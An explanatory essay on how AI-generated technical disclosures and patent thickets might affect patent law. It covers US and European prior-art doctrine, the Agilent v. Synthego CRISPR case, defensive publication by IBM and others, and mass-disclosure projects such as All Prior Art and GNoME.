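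But this happened only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the American telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so other companies could use its telephone patents freely but had hardly anyone to sell to. Patents were only one of several obstacles in telephones, whereas they had been the main one in other industries. Similarly, if a company patented battery chemistry extensively and also controlled the supply of lithium, freeing the patents might do little to help its rivals.

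### Thickets that did little harm

Smartphones are the standard counterexample to fears about patent thickets. A phone may use thousands of patented inventions, many essential to standards such as 4G. If the patent owners were abusing their position, one would expect high prices and slow progress. Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine (2015) found that quality-adjusted prices in industries that rely on standard-essential patents fell quickly compared with those in other industries. They also found that prices did not start falling faster after the *eBay* decision made it harder for patent owners to shut down production.

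This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't rule out that better chips would have made phones even cheaper without the thicket. Phone companies also have protections that a battery maker might lack. Owners of patents essential to a standard usually promise to license them to everyone on fair and reasonable terms, while a company that patents 10,000 additives has made no such promise. Owners who make the promise sometimes break it or argue about what it means, as Shapiro describes in a dispute over Motorola's modem patents, but they can't easily refuse a licence altogether.

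Cross-licensing is another reason thickets often do less damage than their size suggests. Two manufacturers with a thousand patents each can agree not to enforce them against each other, since each could shut the other down. If neither pays the other per unit sold, the agreement doesn't raise prices for their customers. Cross-licensing does little for a company without patents, which may be why the harm in the court study fell so heavily on small companies.

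Many people also ignore patents. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed several hundred academic biomedical researchers in 2005 and found that only about 5% regularly checked for patents that might affect their work. About 1% had delayed a project by more than a month because of someone else's patent, and none had abandoned one. Suing a university laboratory rarely makes sense, because it has no sales to claim a share of and may become a customer.

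Companies that sell products take a greater risk, but many of them also do little checking for patents. Corporate patent lawyers told Cockburn and MacGarvie that clearing one complicated product could mean reviewing thousands of patents. For many companies, it is cheaper to launch the product and deal with any patent owner who complains.

### Can companies go on ignoring patents?

AI could change this habit by making it much cheaper to check a product against thousands of patents. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 additive patents would take about ten months and, at $500 an hour, cost more than $800,000. An AI system could do a first pass in a day and leave the lawyer with perhaps fifty patents that seem close to the product.

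This should help manufacturers most while they are still designing a product, when they can find the troublesome patents and pick a different additive. Patent owners then have fewer opportunities for hold-up. But the search won't find applications that are still secret or claims that owners haven't written yet.

Patent owners can use the same software to look for infringers. Today the owner of a large portfolio may never notice that a small company is using one of its inventions, and many small companies rely on this. An AI system could compare every claim with product manuals, technical papers and laboratory analyses of rival batteries, and these companies would then lose much of their protection. The system would work less well for manufacturing methods that leave no trace in the finished product.

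Cheap patent searches also create a legal problem for the companies that run them. US courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, so some lawyers have long told engineers not to read patents. A company whose software flagged a patent before launch will find it harder to claim that it infringed by accident. It can reduce the risk by getting a lawyer's opinion on each flagged patent, but this adds to the cost of searching.

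Whether patents become harder to ignore therefore depends a lot on what owners do after they find an infringer. A lawsuit still costs far more than a search, so an owner with 10,000 patents would probably send many more letters asking for royalties than it could follow up in court. Small companies might pay even if a lawsuit were unlikely. University researchers would probably notice little change, since finding them was never the main difficulty in enforcing patents against them.

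### How much carries over to machine-written patents?

The software study allows a rough estimate of what a flood of patents could do. If one company added 10,000 patents to an average market with 2,384, the total would rise about fivefold. If newcomers reacted as they did in Cockburn and MacGarvie's data, the entry rate would fall by about 40–73%.

The calculation probably overstates the effect in batteries. It assumes that the new patents are as good as the old ones, since the study held quality constant. It also assumes that rivals react to one owner as they would to hundreds. The patents in the average software market cited earlier patents belonging to 607 owners, and a newcomer might have to deal with several of them. If a single owner held the patents, the newcomer would need only one agreement, provided the owner was willing.

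The effect of patents also depends on the field. Additives are chemicals, and in chemicals Galasso and Schankerman found no sign that patents held back later inventions. A chemical patent usually covers a clearly defined substance, so the patent owner and a company seeking a license know what they are bargaining over. A finished battery cell is more like electronics, because it combines electrodes, separators, additives and control software that different companies may have patented. A thicket would probably harm companies that make whole cells more than those that sell additives.

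The British measure of thickets counts groups of three companies that block each other, so it would barely register a single company's portfolio, however large. Galasso and Schankerman found that patents blocked less where ownership was more concentrated. But in their data the four largest owners in a field together held an average of only 6.7% of its patents, so the finding is very weak evidence about a field in which one company holds 80%. There may be no other supplier of a suitable additive there, and the owner's refusal to license could be final.

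Rivals could respond by using AI to build their own patent portfolios. The semiconductor companies built theirs without AI, and in software, companies that had their own patents were much more likely to enter a market. If drafting were cheap, a start-up could patent a few hundred improvements to the dominant company's additives and offer to trade licenses.

The trade works only if the dominant company wants to use those improvements or makes products that the start-up's patents cover. An AI developer that licenses additives but doesn't make batteries has no battery production that a court could stop. The start-up could threaten to sue the developer's customers instead, but it may hope to sell to those same battery makers.

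## Does a machine-generated document count as prior art?

A company that can't match a rival's patents might publish whatever the rival hasn't patented yet, but this blocks the rival's later patents only if the published documents count as prior art. In the United States, a machine-written document probably counts if people in the field could find it with an ordinary search and could make what it describes, even if nobody has read it or tested anything in it. A huge, disorderly database probably doesn't count. Both predictions rest on cases about documents that people wrote.

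The patent statute bars a patent if the invention was already patented, described in a printed publication, in public use, on sale or "otherwise available to the public". It doesn't require the author of a publication to be human. Courts also count web pages as printed publications.

### Could anyone have found the document?

Courts treat a document as a printed publication if people skilled and interested in the subject could have found it with reasonable diligence. The party relying on the document doesn't have to show that anyone read it.

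In several cases, whether a document counted as prior art depended on how a library or website had indexed it. In *In re Hall* (1986), a single copy of a doctoral thesis in one German library counted because the library had listed it in a special catalogue of dissertations. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), student theses did not count because the catalogue listed them only by author and title, so a researcher interested in the subject would have needed to know who had written about it. *In re Lister* (2009) applied the same idea to databases. A document was accessible if people could search the database by keyword, but not if they could search only by the author's name or the first word of the title.

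An online document can count as prior art without proof that it was indexed if it appeared on a well-known website. In *Voter Verified v. Premier Election Solutions* (2012), the Federal Circuit accepted an article about electronic voting without proof that any search engine had listed it, because people in the field knew the site well. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), the court rejected a report that a graduate student had posted on a University of Maryland web page. Groupon, which relied on the report, hadn't shown either that a search engine would have found it or that the page was a prominent forum for the subject.

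Judges have sometimes ruled that a document could be found with reasonable diligence even when finding it was hard. Yordy cites a 2006 case about drawings that an applicant had removed from a Canadian patent application. To see them, a person had to visit the patent office in Hull, Quebec, and ask for the file. The court still counted the drawings as prior art, although one judge objected that no index or abstract revealed their existence.

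### Villasenor's case against huge databases

Villasenor argues that massive databases of machine-written text should fail both the index test and the forum test. A search engine may list an entry, but engineers won't find it if that takes an extremely specific query they have no reason to type. He compares this to the useless catalogue in *Cronyn*. In his view, a forum is prominent because people publish serious work there. That doesn't describe All Prior Art, whose creators say most of its output is nonsense.

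His more basic objection is that it is unreasonable to treat a text's contents as part of the skilled person's knowledge if nobody has ever understood the text. The skilled person is a legal fiction, but one based on what people in a field know.

Villasenor considers several replies. In *Blue Calypso*, the court complained that there was no evidence of a successful search "using any combination of search words", so a publisher could argue that one successful query is enough, however strange. The publisher could also post a second database that lists, for every entry, a query that finds it. The site might also become prominent once patent applicants began to worry about it. Since the law presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, it may not matter whether a real engineer would bother to look.

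The list of queries probably wouldn't persuade a court. It would show that someone who already knows what an entry contains can find it, but that was also true of the theses in *Cronyn*. The argument from the skilled person's knowledge is circular, because the law presumes that this person knows only the documents that already count as prior art.

Villasenor's objection is much weaker against an orderly list of battery additives than against nonsense text. A battery chemist would naturally search for "electrolyte additives" and could then look for a particular molecule by its name or structure. Better search tools may weaken the objection further. Villasenor raises the possibility that an entry too hard to find today could become easy to find later. If an AI search system could find the entry by 2028, the entry might count against patent applications filed after that.

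A publisher might also try to rely on the phrase "otherwise available to the public", which Congress added in 2011. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that the phrase covers material that doesn't fit neatly into the other categories, but didn't explain what that material is. Villasenor argues that it can't cover everything on the internet, because then a text posted for one hour would count as prior art.

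The safest course for a publisher is to publish where examiners routinely search, such as in the databases where patent offices put applications. An application remains prior art even if the applicant abandons it. At the USPTO's current fees, a large company could file a 500-page application describing twenty additives on each page for about $5,600, or 56 cents per additive. The application would have to name a human inventor, though, which again raises the problem of who conceived the additives.

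### Who must prove that the description works?

A document can't destroy the novelty of a later claim unless it enables a skilled person to make what it describes, but the courts presume that a document meets this requirement. In *Amgen v. Hoechst Marion Roussel* (2003), the Federal Circuit applied this presumption to everything an earlier patent describes, including what it doesn't claim. The court extended the presumption to other publications in *In re Antor Media* (2012).

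An examiner who finds an applicant's additive in an earlier document can therefore reject the claim without checking whether anyone could have made the additive from that document. The applicant must then show that a skilled person probably couldn't have done so without undue experimentation. If the applicant succeeds, the examiner can reply with further evidence. Yordy points out that it is hard to prove what a hypothetical skilled person could not have done, and some applicants may decide it isn't worth trying.

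Prior art also has to meet a lower standard than a patent. A patent must explain how to make and use everything it claims, while an earlier publication only has to enable a skilled person to make one thing that falls within the later claim. It doesn't have to explain what the thing is good for. In *Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2005), the Federal Circuit added that a publication doesn't have to prove that the invention works. Part of the reason for the difference, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2025), is that the stricter standard prevents patent owners from getting a broader monopoly than their disclosure justifies, and a publication gives nobody a monopoly.

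A document can need far less detail to block a patent than to support one. The application for a patent on treating Alzheimer's disease with galantamine was barely one page long and too thin to support the patent, but the same page might have been enough to block it if somebody else had published it earlier.

A published description can also become more effective as prior art over time. Courts let a skilled person's knowledge fill gaps in a document, and they assess that knowledge as of the later applicant's filing date. Suppose that in 2027 a website names a molecule that nobody can make. If a new technique makes the synthesis routine by 2032, the page can block a patent application for the molecule filed in 2033, even though its publisher contributed nothing to the technique.

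### *Agilent v. Synthego* and the untested molecules

The Federal Circuit applied these rules to untested molecules in June 2025. Agilent had patented chemically modified guide RNAs, the molecules that lead the CRISPR gene-editing system to its target. The modifications keep cells from destroying the guides too quickly. Its competitor Synthego challenged two of the patents with an earlier, abandoned international patent application known as Pioneer Hi-Bred.

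According to Agilent Technologies' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the 146-page document proposed every known type of modification in every possible position, which allowed more than a quadrillion quadrillion combinations. The document reported only one experiment, which used guides made of DNA and failed. Synthego worked backwards from Agilent's claims and found four RNA sequences in the document that had the right modifications. The document reported no tests of these sequences, and Agilent had data suggesting that two of them didn't work.

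The Patent Trial and Appeal Board doubted the data and held the patents invalid. Synthego's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains why. Chemists had used the same modifications for decades to protect RNA in other settings, and could make a guide in about a day with commercial equipment. Agilent's own results also counted against it, because only 7 of the roughly 250 guides it had tested failed to cut DNA. This suggested that a skilled person could have expected most of them to work.

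Agilent's claims required the guides to function with CRISPR, so the earlier document had to disclose that function too. The Board found it enough that the document called its molecules "guide polynucleotides" and defined these as molecules that work with the CRISPR enzyme. This part of the decision could help mass publishers a lot, because an AI system can attach a suitable label to every molecule it lists.

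The Federal Circuit upheld the Board's decision. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Decision Invalidating Agilent’s CRISPR Patents* (2025) reports that the judges required only one workable example in the earlier document. Patently-O's *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* (2025) recounts that the law professor Mark Lemley had argued for Agilent at the hearing that the document "threw everything at the wall". He said that a reference shouldn't count as enabling if it amounts to advice to try anything and finding the molecules that work takes extensive trial and error.

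Courts have sometimes accepted an argument of this kind. In *Impax v. Aventis*, the court found that describing an extensive range of compounds with only broad guidance on doses did not enable a particular treatment. Akin Gump's *Federal Circuit Clarifies That Enablement of Prior Art Is a Separate and Distinct Inquiry* notes that the judges in Agilent's later case distinguished it from *Impax* because Pioneer Hi-Bred had spelled out particular sequences and the chemistry was familiar. A machine-written list with a separate entry for every molecule would look more like Pioneer Hi-Bred's disclosure on this point, even if it contained millions of entries.

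Agilent took the case to the Supreme Court and warned the justices about a hypothetical AI system that lists every compound that chemists can make and that anyone has ever considered as a cancer cure. The list could prevent a drug company from patenting one of those compounds, even if the company later spent heavily to prove that the compound works.

Synthego called the implications for AI speculative and overstated. It also argued that the presumption of enablement hadn't decided the case, because the Board had kept the final burden of proof on Synthego and had relied on evidence. Agilent Technologies answered in its *Reply Brief* (2026) that the presumption had still spared Synthego from offering proof on an essential part of its challenge. The Court declined to hear the case on March 30, 2026, as Kass reported in *High Court Turns Away CRISPR Patent Validity Dispute* (2026). That leaves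 the decision in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

Agilent's warning is partly right. Its imaginary list contains only compounds that chemists can already make, so a drug company would struggle to show that the list wasn't enabling. The company might still patent a nonobvious formulation or dose, but a claim to the compound itself is usually worth much more. The warning applies less well to compounds that are hard to make, or to claims that depend on unpredictable effects.

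### Why a useless recipe can still block a patent

A document can count towards obviousness even if it doesn't enable a reader to make or use anything it describes. The Federal Circuit has held that a description of a device that doesn't work is still prior art for everything a reader can learn from it.

Suppose a machine-written page describes a new additive and gives a synthesis that can't work, but correctly explains that adding a fluorine atom at one position helps form a protective film on the electrode. An examiner can't use this page alone to show that the additive isn't novel. But the examiner can combine the page's idea with a workable synthesis from a journal article and argue that the additive was obvious. For obviousness, the documents only have to enable the invention together.

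This is probably the easiest way for flawed machine-written text to affect patents. The text still has to be accessible, and the examiner needs a reason why a skilled person would have combined the documents. A page that lists a thousand possible changes without explaining any of them gives that person little reason to try a particular one.

### Three versions of the electrolyte list

If the owner of the 10,000 electrolyte additives posted them on a public website, sorted by chemical family and open to search engines, the list should pass the accessibility test. Its effect as prior art would then depend mainly on how much it discloses.

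A machine-generated document that only names molecules can still block patents on many of the molecules themselves. Chemists can make many small molecules by standard methods, so a later applicant would have to show that those methods would not work for the molecule in question. The applicant should succeed if nobody yet knew how to make it. A single name can also defeat a claim to a whole family of molecules if a skilled person could have made the named molecule. The applicant would then have to narrow the claim.

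A list of bare names would do much less harm to a claim on a battery whose electrolyte contains between 0.5 and 3 percent of compound X. The list gives no percentage, so it doesn't contain every element of the claim. To reject the claim based on the list, an examiner would have to argue that choosing the right amount was obvious.

If the AI system adds a synthesis for each molecule, the applicant has a harder task. One failed attempt at a recipe isn't enough, because a skilled chemist might have corrected the error or used another standard method. An applicant with one additive could afford to investigate, but an applicant claiming a family that includes 300 of the listed molecules might have to investigate all of them. If each attempt cost $5,000, this would come to $1.5 million, while the publisher would have spent almost nothing to generate the recipes.

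Real test data would add little to a challenge to novelty, because prior art doesn't have to prove that an invention works. Data would matter more for obviousness. They would give a battery maker a reason to choose one additive over the other 9,999 and to expect good results from it, so they could threaten claims to useful amounts of the additive, mixtures containing it and its close chemical relatives. Data would also help against a claim that requires a specific result, such as a battery that lasts 20% longer. A label was enough for Agilent's guides, but a court might want more than that where results are harder to predict.

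An AI system could also fabricate data, which could even help later applicants. If the website wrongly reported that an additive ruins batteries, someone who discovered that it works could argue that the published results had pointed away from the invention.

### Should somebody have to understand the text first?

Under Yordy's proposal, a publication would count as prior art only once someone has recognized that it describes an invention. He adapts this from conception, a requirement that inventors must meet. A journal article would pass automatically, because its author and editors understood it. Machine-written text would need evidence of this recognition, such as a reader's written analysis or a working example. Examiners would treat an anonymous post as machine-written if nobody could trace it to a person.

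He compares the software of the time to a monkey at a typewriter. The monkey might produce a wonderful book, but the public would gain nothing from it until somebody read it and saw its value. An inventor who loses a patent because of such a text may keep the invention secret or never develop it, and the public gets nothing useful in return.

Yordy's proposal would exclude fewer machine-generated documents from the prior art today than it would have in 2021. He wrote about programs that rearranged the words of old patents, but he would also accept an AI system's recognition of an invention, which simulated tests might prove. Current systems can do far more than rearrange words, and OpenAI and Ginkgo have connected one to a laboratory. A publisher could also pay chemists to read every description. If a person can become the inventor of a machine's idea by reading it, then reading the description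 should also make it prior art.

A recognition test would therefore remove a lot of junk without stopping a well-funded publisher. It would also make examiners investigate who had understood a document and when. Yordy admits that the owner of the AI system may be the only one with that evidence. An owner that wanted to block patents would supply it, but one that later changed its mind could withhold it.

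Courts also probably couldn't adopt the test without Congress. Yordy thinks the Federal Circuit could do it by treating recognition as part of being "available to the public". But courts have long counted documents as prior art without asking whether anyone had read them. And if a correct recipe turns up in an ordinary search, it seems odd to say that it isn't available to the public.

Yordy also proposes dropping the presumption of enablement, so that whoever relies on a publication must show that a skilled reader could make the invention from it. He argues that this party can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than the other side. He suggests keeping the presumption for granted patents, since an examiner has already checked those. The main drawback is that examiners would have more to prove in each rejection.

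This change looks more practical than a recognition test because nobody would have to determine whether a machine wrote the text. Banerjee's tests of AI detectors showed that software can't do that reliably for patent claims. But the change would protect inventors only from documents whose recipes don't work. As AI systems get better at chemistry, more of their recipes will work, and dropping the presumption will make less difference.

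### Mistakes in both directions

According to *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?* (Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette, 2025), examiners who trust plausible text too readily may grant a patent to someone who hasn't explained how to make the invention work. They may also refuse a patent to someone who has explained this, because an earlier machine-written document appeared to describe the same thing.

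Three researchers, one of them a former patent examiner, tested ChatGPT-4o and two patent-drafting tools, according to Stanford University. They asked for specifications of two existing technologies in fluid dynamics and two hypothetical ones. The drafts for the existing technologies had some errors but generally contained enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce the technologies. For the hypothetical ones, every tool produced credible-looking text but no workable solution. The researchers thought the drafts would often have satisfied an examiner.

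The test covered only four technologies, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the error rate would probably be lower today. But better writing also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. An examiner who can't tell whether a synthesis works is likely to rely on the presumption of enablement, and the applicant then has to pay for an experiment to find out.

Both mistakes could harm the same inventor. Suppose a company files a machine-written application in 2027 for an additive it can't make. In 2030 a chemist works out how to make it. If the company has obtained a patent, she may need its permission to sell her additive. Even if the company has abandoned its application, the published text may prevent her from patenting the additive. In either case she could argue that the company never enabled anyone to make it, but she would have to prove that.

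### What the US patent office asked

In its April 2024 request for comments, the USPTO asked whether the statute requires prior art to have a human author, and whether machine-written documents deserve the same presumption of enablement as others. It also asked how to treat documents that contain AI hallucinations, and whether people who submit machine-written prior art should have to disclose that a machine wrote it. The agency said it hadn't taken a position. At that point, its rules for examiners didn't distinguish between human and machine authors.

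In an earlier consultation, opened in 2019, most respondents saw no prior art issues unique to AI and preferred to rely on the existing tests. Others have since argued for treating some machine output differently. Agilent's petition quotes the drug company Novartis, which said in 2024 that large machine-made lists of theoretical compounds shouldn't defeat a patent if they were speculative, inoperable or not enabling. The American Intellectual Property Law Association worried about the burden on applicants who would have to show, document by document, that many publications weren't enabling.

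IBM wanted a broader change. It told the agency that no printed publication cited by an examiner should get the presumption, whether a human or an AI wrote it. IBM took this position even though it used to publish a great many defensive disclosures, which are less useful when prior art is weaker.

Agilent Technologies told the Supreme Court that American innovators had objected "loudly and uniformly" to the presumption, but it chose the comments that supported its own case. Drug companies have a particular interest in the issue because their business depends on patents on single molecules. A manufacturer that mainly wants to avoid other people's patents would gain from more prior art.

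The USPTO followed the request with a public listening session, which it announced in *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (PHOSITA is lawyers' shorthand for the skilled person). Even firm guidance from the agency wouldn't settle the matter, because judges decide what the statute means. The agency could tell examiners to be more sceptical of machine-written lists, but a company accused of infringement could still use such a list in court.

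### Europe and the product nobody could copy

European law defines prior art as everything available to the public before the filing date. As in the United States, a written description normally destroys novelty only if it enables a skilled person to carry out the invention. So a list of molecules that nobody can make should have limited effect in Europe too.

A different rule now applies to products on the market. In July 2025 the highest board of the European Patent Office (EPO) decided case G 1/23, which concerned a material for solar cells. The board held that a product on sale counts as prior art even if a skilled person couldn't have reproduced it, according to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 2 July 2025 concerning decision G 1/23 (“Solar cell”)* (2025). Public technical information about the product, such as a data sheet, counts as well.

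The European Patent Office's Enlarged Board decided that a product can count as prior art if people can obtain it on the market, even if they can't make it. According to Mondaq's *EPO Enlarged Board Clarifies Publicly Available Products Are Prior Art Even If Irreproducible*, the board reasoned that requiring people to be able to make a product from scratch would exclude almost all materials, because every product ultimately depends on starting materials, such as chemical elements, that nobody can make.

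The decision helps a battery maker that keeps an additive secret. Once the battery is on sale in Europe, a rival can't argue that the additive is still new just because nobody could copy it. But the decision does little for someone who only publishes descriptions, because the board relied on people's ability to buy the product, and nobody can buy an additive that exists only as a description. To benefit, the publisher of the 10,000 additives would have to make them and put them on sale.

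## How much technology can mass disclosure keep unpatented?

Random machine-written text keeps almost nothing unpatented, because there are too many possible inventions to list. A publisher that used AI to pick out the most promising inventions in one field could block patents on many of them, though usually not on every way of making or using them. For decades, companies have published human-written descriptions of inventions to keep others from patenting them. Patent examiners consult these publications, but nobody appears to have measured how many patents they have prevented.

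### IBM's bulletin

IBM published its Technical Disclosure Bulletin from 1958 to 1998. In *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012) counted 119 disclosures in the Bulletin's first year, when IBM also filed 378 patent applications. In 1990 IBM published 4,229 disclosures and patented about one in five of the inventions its researchers reported.

IBM had an unusual reason to publish so much. To settle an antitrust case in 1956, it had agreed to license its patents to anyone who asked, so a patent gave it little more than the freedom to use its own invention. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings estimate that another antitrust case, which began in 1969, raised the share of inventions IBM published by about 19 percentage points. IBM also rewarded its researchers for defensive disclosures, giving them one career point for each, compared with three for a patent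 and none for a scientific paper.

Fewer than 10% of the inventors had a very highly cited patent, but they produced more than 21% of the disclosures, which suggests that IBM wasn't disclosing only its minor inventions. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings argue that IBM's openness helped other companies enter the markets for software, storage and chips, where some became serious competitors.

IBM changed its patent policy in 1989, when it had a new head of research and weakening finances, according to *An Organizational Perspective on Patenting and Open Innovation*. Its licensing income rose from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion in 2000. Part of that increase came from enforcing patents it had previously let others infringe, so not all of it was income IBM had given up by publishing.

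Examiners used the bulletin. BlueIron IP's *How are IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletins used in patent examination?* quotes the USPTO's manual, which lists the bulletins among the holdings of the agency's libraries and gives a standard abbreviation for citing them. This fits Hattenbach and Glucoft's report that IBM's disclosures forced competitors to narrow their claims.

### How much do human-written disclosures block?

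The journal *Research Disclosure* has a stronger official position than most defensive publications because it has been on the list of literature that patent offices must search for international applications since 2001. *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System* (Ganglmair and Kann, 2025) covers about 48,000 of its disclosures from six decades. The USPTO receives roughly ten times that many applications in a single year.

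Ganglmair and Kann used a language model to match these disclosures with the most similar US patents. In physics, more than 60% of the disclosures from the early 1990s had appeared before anyone filed the three most similar patents, and close to 40% before anyone filed the ten most similar. A defensive publication therefore often leaves room for very similar patents. They don't suggest that the USPTO should have refused these patents, since two documents about cooling a laser can use similar words for different solutions.

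The study can't show how many patents the journal stopped, because it compares disclosures only with patents the USPTO granted. The data leave out applications that failed because of a disclosure and applications that companies decided not to file. US patents cite some of the disclosures, including an anonymous one from 1994 about cooling semiconductor lasers, but a citation doesn't mean the document defeated a claim.

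Researchers could find out how often examiners rely on *Research Disclosure* or IBM's bulletin by counting the rejections that do so in a sample. Yelderman (2019) did similar work for *Prior Art in Inter Partes Review*, collecting every final decision over twelve months in which the Patent Trial and Appeal Board cancelled a claim and recording the documents that the Board relied on.

A place on the official list could matter a great deal to a mass publisher, because examiners must search the collections on it. WIPO documents set out a plan to review the non-patent literature on the list in May 2026 and adopt a revised version later that year.

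Technical Disclosure Commons is a newer website where companies and individuals publish inventions. Publishing and searching are free, and Google Patents can index the whole collection, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*. LOT Network, a group of companies that protect one another from some patent lawsuits, has put the collection at more than 1,500 publications. There don't appear to be any public figures on how often examiners or courts rely on them.

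### Hundreds of millions of random texts

All Prior Art, the early attempt at mass disclosure, strings together phrases from US patents and published applications. *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (Schneider, 2022) reproduces one result. It starts with a wearable device that has a battery in its strap, moves on to a computer memory and a soil treatment, and ends with instructions for sealing a battery case.

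The project had published more than 570 million of these texts by March 2022. Schneider thought they could legally count as prior art, but reported that no federal court opinion had cited them as such in six years. Yordy explains that the texts are so poor because the software starts with words and rearranges them without ever representing the object they describe, whereas a human author first has an idea and then describes it.

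All Prior Art relies on volume to produce a few good inventions. Its creators predicted that a large institution with many servers and deep learning could do much better, and might also flood the patent office with applications.

All the Patents, a more orderly project, uses a language model to group existing patent claims by meaning, and its creators promise to publish every possible combination of them. Anyone threatened by a patent on a recombination of old ideas could then cite the dataset as prior art. The project's website doesn't give the number of combinations published so far or an example of anyone using one against a patent.

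The inspiration was All the Music, which generated more than 400 billion melodies and put them in the public domain. But a short melody combines only a few different notes, and the world's patents contain far more claims than that. Even 10 million claims would make about 50 trillion pairs. At one kilobyte each, the pairs would fill 50 petabytes, which a large technology company could store. Groups of three would take more than three million times as much space.

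Two claims placed side by side also seldom describe an invention that uses both. To destroy a later claim's novelty, a single document must show the elements arranged as they are in that claim. For example, a claim on a bicycle brake followed by a claim on an electric motor doesn't describe how to charge a battery by braking.

### Three in a million

Random text can cover only a small share of possible inventions. Suppose technology consists of 100,000 components and every invention combines three of them. There are then 100,000 × 99,999 × 99,998 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>, possible inventions. We divide by six because the order of the three components doesn't matter.

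If each of the 570 million texts coherently described a different combination, they would cover about 3 in every million possible combinations. If inventors then patented 300,000 combinations at random, the texts would already describe about one of them. At the pace of its first six years, the project would need about 1.75 million years to cover every combination.

| Components in each invention | Possible inventions | Share covered by 570 million texts |
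|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 billion | 11% |
| 3 | 170 trillion | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 4 million trillion | 0.00000001% |

Coverage is surprisingly high for pairs of components, so brute force could work for very simple inventions. For anything more complicated, it fails even under generous assumptions. If each text also made a hundred similar combinations obvious, the collection would still cover only about 0.03% of three-component inventions. The same three components can usually fit together in several ways, so the true number of inventions is larger.

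### Letting a model choose

The calculation treats every combination as equally likely to matter, but hardly anyone wants to combine a soil treatment with a computer memory. A model trained on patents, papers and experimental results can skip such combinations and describe those inventors are likely to reach.

Suppose there are a million possible electrolyte additives, and 200 of them will be worth patenting over the next ten years. A publisher that discloses 10,000 at random will include two of the valuable ones on average. If it instead discloses a model's 10,000 best candidates, and those include 120 of the valuable ones, it can block patents on 60% of the valuable molecules.

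AI systems can already rank candidates this well for some properties. In 2023 Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals. At first, detailed calculations confirmed fewer than 6% of its proposed structures as stable. The share rose to more than 80% after GNoME had trained on the results for several rounds. But stability is much easier to calculate than commercial value, and a stable crystal may have no practical use.

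Better ranking also helps the companies that want patents. If a battery maker has a similar model, it will find many of the same additives and may file first. The publisher won't know, because the application stays secret for up to 18 months, and publishing the additive after the filing has no effect on the application. Mass disclosure therefore works best when the publisher has a better model than its rivals or starts earlier. The publisher would also have to keep adding to its list, because new materials and methods create combinations that earlier versions couldn't include.

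### AlphaFold's proteins and GNoME's crystals

Scientists sometimes create prior art on a huge scale without trying to block patents. In 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded a free database of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold to more than 200 million entries. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals and released the structures of about 380,000 of the most stable. Researchers know both collections and can search them, so they are much more likely to count as prior art than a database of nonsense.

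AlphaFold's database probably blocks few patents directly. It adds predicted shapes for proteins whose sequences were already public, and the United States doesn't allow patents on natural proteins as such. A company can still patent a drug that binds to one of the proteins, an engineered version of an enzyme or a better way to produce it. Knowing a protein's shape may make some of these inventions more obvious, but a chemist can rarely tell from the shape which molecule will be a safe and effective drug.

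GNoME's list could block more patents, because each entry identifies a specific compound. An applicant who later claims one of these compounds may have to overcome the presumption that the list enables skilled readers to make it. This may not be hard for many entries, because GNoME predicts that a crystal is stable but doesn't provide a method for making it. DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. But the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

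Even if an entry blocks a patent on the compound itself, much remains patentable, because US law allows patents on new uses of known materials. If a company discovers that one of the crystals carries lithium ions unusually well, it can try to patent batteries that contain the crystal, or a cheaper process for making the crystal. These patents are narrower than one on the crystal itself, since they wouldn't stop anyone from using it in a sensor, but that might not matter to a battery maker.

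An inventor can sometimes also patent one member of a broad class that someone else has published. In *In re Baird* (1994), the Federal Circuit held that a formula covering more than 100 million compounds did not make one particular compound obvious. Courts treat small classes differently. In a 1962 case, the court treated a description that pointed to about twenty compounds as if it had named each one. A publisher is therefore more likely to block patents if it names every compound separately, as GNoME's list does.

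The same applies to mixtures. The European Patent Office generally treats an item chosen from one published list as old, but a combination of items chosen from two lists as new. A publisher with separate lists of 10,000 additives and 50 solvents would leave 500,000 pairs open to patents. An AI system could easily write out all the pairs, but including ten concentrations of each additive and twenty electrode materials would raise the total to 100 million entries.

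### Publishing to hold back the leader

Economists and lawyers have suggested that a company losing a patent race could publish its results to stop the leader from getting the patent. Gideon Parchomovsky made this argument in 2000. Douglas Lichtman, Scott Baker and Kate Kraus developed it the same year, and Baker and Claudio Mezzetti analysed it further in 2005.

*Defensive Publishing* (Henkel and Pangerl, 2008) illustrates the idea with two companies competing for a patent. The leader has made 90% of the advance over the prior art that it needs, and the other company has made 50%. If the second company publishes everything it knows, that 50% becomes prior art. The leader is then only 40% of the way to a patentable advance, and the second company is back at zero.

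By publishing, the trailing company gives up its own progress but may still improve its chances. Before publication, the leader has 10% of its work left and the trailing company has 50%. Afterwards, they have 60% and 100% left. If each company's chance of finishing in a given month is inversely proportional to its remaining work, publishing raises the trailing company's chance of winning from about 17% to about 38%.

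The calculation assumes that the leader learns nothing useful from the publication. Legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg objected that the publication might help the leader finish, or show it how to write claims that avoid the published material. The leader could also use the publication as evidence that a competent rival hadn't found the invention obvious. Publishing may also attract other companies to the race.

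Practitioners were even more sceptical. Henkel and Pangerl interviewed patent professionals, mostly at large German companies, in 2005 and 2006. Of the 36 who gave an opinion on the theory, 26 dismissed it and none knew of a real case. Many pointed out that a company rarely knows how far its competitors have got, and some said that either company would simply patent its intermediate results.

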